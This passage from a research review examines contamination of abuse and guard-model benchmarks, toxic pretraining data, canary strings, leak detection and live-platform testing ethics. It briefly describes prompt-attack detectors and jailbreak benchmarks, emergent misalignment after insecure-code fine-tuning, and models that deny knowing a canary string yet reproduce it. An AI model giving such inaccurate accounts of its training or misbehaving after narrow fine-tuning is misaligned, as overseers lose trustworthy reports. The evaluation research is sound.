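Young acknowledges that this doesn't prove contamination. The new prompts were deliberately less obvious than the public ones, so they may be harder. Developers may also have trained their guard models on similar public prompts but not on these exact ones, which would be distributional contamination. In either case, the public score is a poor guide to how these models handle new prompts. The same could be true of the commercial detectors that did so well on GPT-HateCheck and worse on human-written data, but nobody has shown that they trained on GPT-HateCheck.

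*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even bigger fall for protectai-v2, a published detector of prompt attacks, which are inputs meant to make a chatbot ignore its rules. Its F1 was 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which it had not seen. The detector's narrow purpose could explain some of this fall, because half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful requests, and a detector built to catch manipulation may not be designed to flag a request that is merely harmful. Young also used JailbreakBench, but as one of the public collections. Prompts that are new to an older detector can be in a recent one's training data, so it helps to compare the date a test set appeared with the date each detector was trained.

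Leaked test comments may also raise both recall and the false positive rate. A model that has seen a collection of bullying comments without the labels might associate everything in it with abuse and flag the harmless counterparts too. Counting the pairs in which the detector classifies both replies correctly would reveal this.

### Whether abusive text makes a model abusive

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this helps. They trained small models with one billion parameters on the same clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used Perspective API to score the models' responses to two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and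 RealToxicityPrompts, where lower scores mean less toxic text.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Training on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
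| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to toxicity while it writes. Without any correction, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained on clean text, but after every correction in the table it was the less toxic of the two. Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to form a distinct internal representation of it, which the corrections can then suppress. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did recognise toxic text better, on average, in a model trained with 4chan data. The benefit of steering was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and shrank beyond that.

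The models in the study were tiny by current standards. Perspective reacts mostly to hostile wording, so its scores are little evidence of whether the models also became less likely to write cruel comments in polite language.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives some support to filtering. It describes small models trained on a collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic sentences were responsible for some of the bias. The paper does not report whether later correction would have removed that bias. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely disappeared after later training, although the filtering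 removed text about AI rather than abuse.

SynBullying also contains only about 160,000 tokens, while the mixture with 10% 4chan text contained roughly two billion tokens from 4chan, more than 10,000 times as many. If SynBullying entered a large model's pretraining data, it would be very unlikely to make the model noticeably more abusive.

Removing all abuse from training data would probably make detectors worse. Li and colleagues found that models recognised toxic text better the more of it they had been trained on, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues with the same result. Developers should keep the test comments out of the training data but leave some other abuse in.

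The risk is greater in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model on a small, specialised dataset. A few thousand bullying messages could make up most of that dataset. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly affected the largest ones. The models learned the coding task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem.

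The result for insecure code may not carry over to bullying. Anyone who fine-tunes a generator to write abuse should still check how it answers ordinary questions and keep it separate from models that the public uses. The danger is probably smaller for a detector, because it is trained to label comments "abusive" or "harmless", not to write abuse.

### How canary strings work

A canary string is a unique code included in a test set so that developers can find the set in their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the idea in 2022. A typical string contains 32 random hexadecimal digits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings, so a model has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

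The maker of a bullying test generates a string, publishes it with a short request not to train on the data, and puts it in every file. Training software often splits files into rows, so each row should also carry the string, in a separate column. If the string were inside the comments, detectors would read it during the test, and if it appeared only in the abusive ones, it would reveal which comments were abusive.

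To respect the request, a developer searches the training data for the string and removes every document that contains it. Anyone can check a finished model by giving it the name of the test set and asking for the string, or by supplying the first few digits and asking for the rest. If it answers correctly, its training data almost certainly included a document containing the string. That document may have been a blog post about the test set, so the result doesn't prove that the model was trained on the comments.

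Many test sets include the BIG-bench string inside a longer one, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A developer who filters for the BIG-bench string will then remove those sets too, even without having heard of them. The BIG-bench string alone can't show which test set leaked, so it makes sense to also include a string unique to the test set.

The same post questions whether canary strings have worked. GPT-4, two older Claude models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reproduced one. The last two date from late 2025 and already have successors. Google has confirmed that it filters by the text of benchmark questions, not by canary string. A commenter under the post with direct knowledge of Gemini calls this the stronger method, because it also catches questions copied without the string. The post's author thinks it is weaker and argues that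 developers could use both. For a small set of bullying comments, the string probably matters more, because Google's method depends on knowing which questions to look for, and an obscure test set may not be on the list.

Canary strings have other limits:

- They depend on cooperation. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, they can't stop a developer who has never heard of them or who wants the higher score.
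- People copy comments without them. A screenshot, a table in a paper or a translated version usually contains the comments and not the string.
- A model's denial proves little. A model may answer that it doesn't know a string and then produce it when the question changes. It may also have trained on the data without memorising the digits, especially if they appeared only once.

A canary string costs almost nothing, so there is no good reason to leave it out. It just shouldn't be the only protection.

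### Locking the data away or making it new

The other common measures stop different leaks:

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Scrapers and anonymous downloads | Copies by approved users, and comments sent to hosted models | Somebody has to review requests, and other researchers have to wait |
| Encrypted archive with a published password | Scrapers that collect readable text | Copies that somebody unpacks and posts again | One extra step for each user |
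| Private held-out portion | Direct leaks of the held-out comments | Leaked source threads, familiar patterns and use on hosted detectors | Outsiders can't check the comments or labels |
| Fresh generation for each test | Leaks of earlier comments | Patterns that the same generator repeats | New filtering and labelling each time, and scores that are harder to compare |

Kazemi and colleagues write that access to datasets like SynBullying should be limited to people working on detection, moderation and related research, but their paper gives a public link to the dataset and prints the prompts used to generate it. The limit therefore depends on downloaders following it voluntarily, which a scraper won't do. Becker and colleagues put the data and code from their HateBench reproduction on Zenodo, a research repository, and require permission to open them.

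Public release lets other researchers reread the labels and find mistakes, as they should with labels from a judge model, and lets small teams work without waiting for approval. Requiring approval also protects a dataset less if its makers have already sent it to several hosted models. But SynBullying's makers could have kept most of the advantages of public release, with little extra effort, by publishing an encrypted archive with the password beside it. Any researcher could open it, while a scraper would usually collect only unreadable data.

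A private held-out portion works best when the tester chooses it at random before publishing anything. The public part shows others what the comments look like, and the private part provides the scores. The private comments become less private with each test of a hosted detector, because the test sends them to another company. After a few rounds, the tester can stop using them and publish them with their labels so that outsiders can check the earlier results.

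Lee and colleagues propose generating new test comments partly to avoid contamination. Their method pairs imaginary commenters with trolling strategies at random, so a tester can generate a new set of replies for every test. They suggest that older benchmarks may have become too predictable, since four detectors caught 63% of the comments in the Reddit set CADD but only 31% of fresh comments in the same categories. This is weak evidence of contamination, because GPT-4o wrote the fresh comments and its abuse tends to be mild. Lee and colleagues also published their comments, so these can now be scraped into training data just as the older benchmarks can.

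Newly generated comments can still repeat patterns that a detector learned in training. A detector trained on SynBullying would probably do well on new conversations that GPT-4o wrote from the same instructions, since they would share its style and its usual insults. Changing the generator, the parent posts and the instructions between tests reduces this problem, but it makes a change in score harder to interpret, since the new comments may be easier. The tester should therefore rerun last year's version of a detector on the new batch. If that version is no longer available, the tester can compare scores on a small private set that stays the same from test to test.

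### Checking for a leak

One way to look for leaked comments is to give a model part of a test comment and see whether it can complete the rest. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a method by Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) that prompts the model with the dataset's name, the part of the dataset the text comes from, and the beginning of the text.

Short comments make this test harder, because a model may guess the end of a common insult without having seen it. The tester therefore needs similar unpublished comments for comparison. If a model completes 9 of 100 published comments word for word but only 1 of 100 unpublished ones, guessing is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If it completes 9 of each, the comments are just predictable. Using longer replies also helps, as does including the harmless counterparts, since a model may refuse to finish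 an abusive sentence. The method doesn't work on a moderation service or trained classifier that returns only scores.

If a tester can see the probabilities a model assigns to text, they can look for comments with suspiciously high probabilities. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested such methods on models whose makers had deliberately inserted test items into the training data. They measured success by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

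| Times the item appeared in training | AUROC of the methods tested |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.56 |
| 16 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.98–1.00 |

Methods for detecting test data in a model's training set would probably miss a bullying dataset that a scraper collected once, but one that many people had copied would be easy to detect. Post-training also makes detection harder. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, notes that training on human feedback can erase the probability signals that these methods use.

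The order of the comments can also indicate whether a model has seen the test file. Wei and colleagues cite a method by Oren and colleagues (2024) for test sets whose items are in random order. The tester shuffles the file 99 times and measures the probability the model assigns to the published order and to each shuffle. If the model has never seen the file, the chance that it assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles is 1 in 100. Anyone publishing a test set can make this check possible by shuffling the comments first and recording the order.

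None of these checks measures how much a leak changed the score, but a tester can estimate this by comparing the detector's results on old and newly written comments. The survey mentions a similar study, in which GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems published after its training data ended. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult, and new comments often differ from old ones in slang, topic or generator. Young's comparison of guard models has this weakness.

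To check for leaks, the tester writes all the comments at once, picks half of the parent posts at random, publishes those posts with their replies, and keeps the rest private. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally hard, apart from chance. A year later, the tester runs new detectors on both halves. If a detector does clearly better on the published half, a leak is the most likely explanation. The tester splits by post because a leaked reply could help a detector classify a private reply under the same post.

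This comparison needs a lot of comments. With 400 unrelated abusive replies in each half and a recall of about 0.85, the margin of error on the difference is about ±5 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of 10 points but could hide one of 3. The margin would be wider if replies were grouped under the same posts. Running an older detector, trained before the comments existed, can show whether the published half happened to be easier.

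Developers who control the training data can go further and correct the score. Wei and colleagues propose adding some test items to the training data on purpose, at known rates, to learn what a memorised item looks like for that model. They then estimate the score without the leak:

corrected score = (1/n) × Σ [pᵢ × cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × yᵢ]

Here n is the number of items and pᵢ is the probability that the model memorised item i. The result yᵢ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and cᵢ is the estimated probability that it would have been right without the leak.

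Suppose a test has 100 abusive replies, 20 of which leaked into the training data. The detector flags all 20 and 60 of the other 80, so its recall looks like 80%. Dropping the leaked replies gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the leaked replies were unusually subtle, and the detector would have caught only half of them without the leak, the formula gives (10 + 60) / 100, or 70%. In the experiments, as few as 10 planted items were enough to estimate the probability of memorisation, but estimating what a model would have done without the leak took much more data. Outside testers can't use the method on a commercial detector, because they can't add anything to its training data.

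### Tests on live platforms

Researchers who post synthetic abuse on a real platform to see what its moderators remove will expose strangers to it, even if they control the target account. Some of those strangers may have been bullied, and others may join in or spend time defending a person who doesn't exist. Moderators will also have to deal with the reports.

The researcher also loses control of the text. Scrapers will collect the comments without labels or a canary string, and people may quote or screenshot them before the researcher deletes them. Archives such as Pushshift, where Lee and colleagues got their Reddit threads, may store them as ordinary human comments. Another team could then mistake them for real abuse and compare synthetic abuse against them.

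A recent precedent involved persuasion rather than abuse. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to Willison's April 2025 blog post, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the team used dozens of accounts and told neither the moderators nor the users. Comments from one account described a Hispanic wife and her family's immigration history, all invented.

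The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that it was "not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects." They complained to the university, which said at the time that the project had produced important insights and that the risks were minimal.

The defence would be weaker for bullying. The Zurich team could say that people came to the forum to argue and that researchers had reviewed every comment for harm before it went up. But people don't go on social media to be humiliated, and a reviewer can't remove the harm from a comment that has to be abusive for the test to work.

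The results of a live test would also be hard to interpret. Willison points out that the Zurich bots were free to invent personal stories, so any advantage over human debaters might have come from lying. Similarly, a live test of moderation wouldn't measure the detector's recall, because the researcher can't tell why a comment was removed or left up. If a comment disappears after six hours, software may have caught it, a user may have reported it or a moderator may have happened to see it. If it stays up, the detector may have flagged it and a moderator may have decided to leave it.

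Researchers can learn more by running the detector on a private forum where every participant is an adult who has agreed to take part, or by sending it the post and replies directly. Platforms can test a new detector on real comments by recording what it would have flagged while the existing system continues to moderate, so nobody has to post new abuse.
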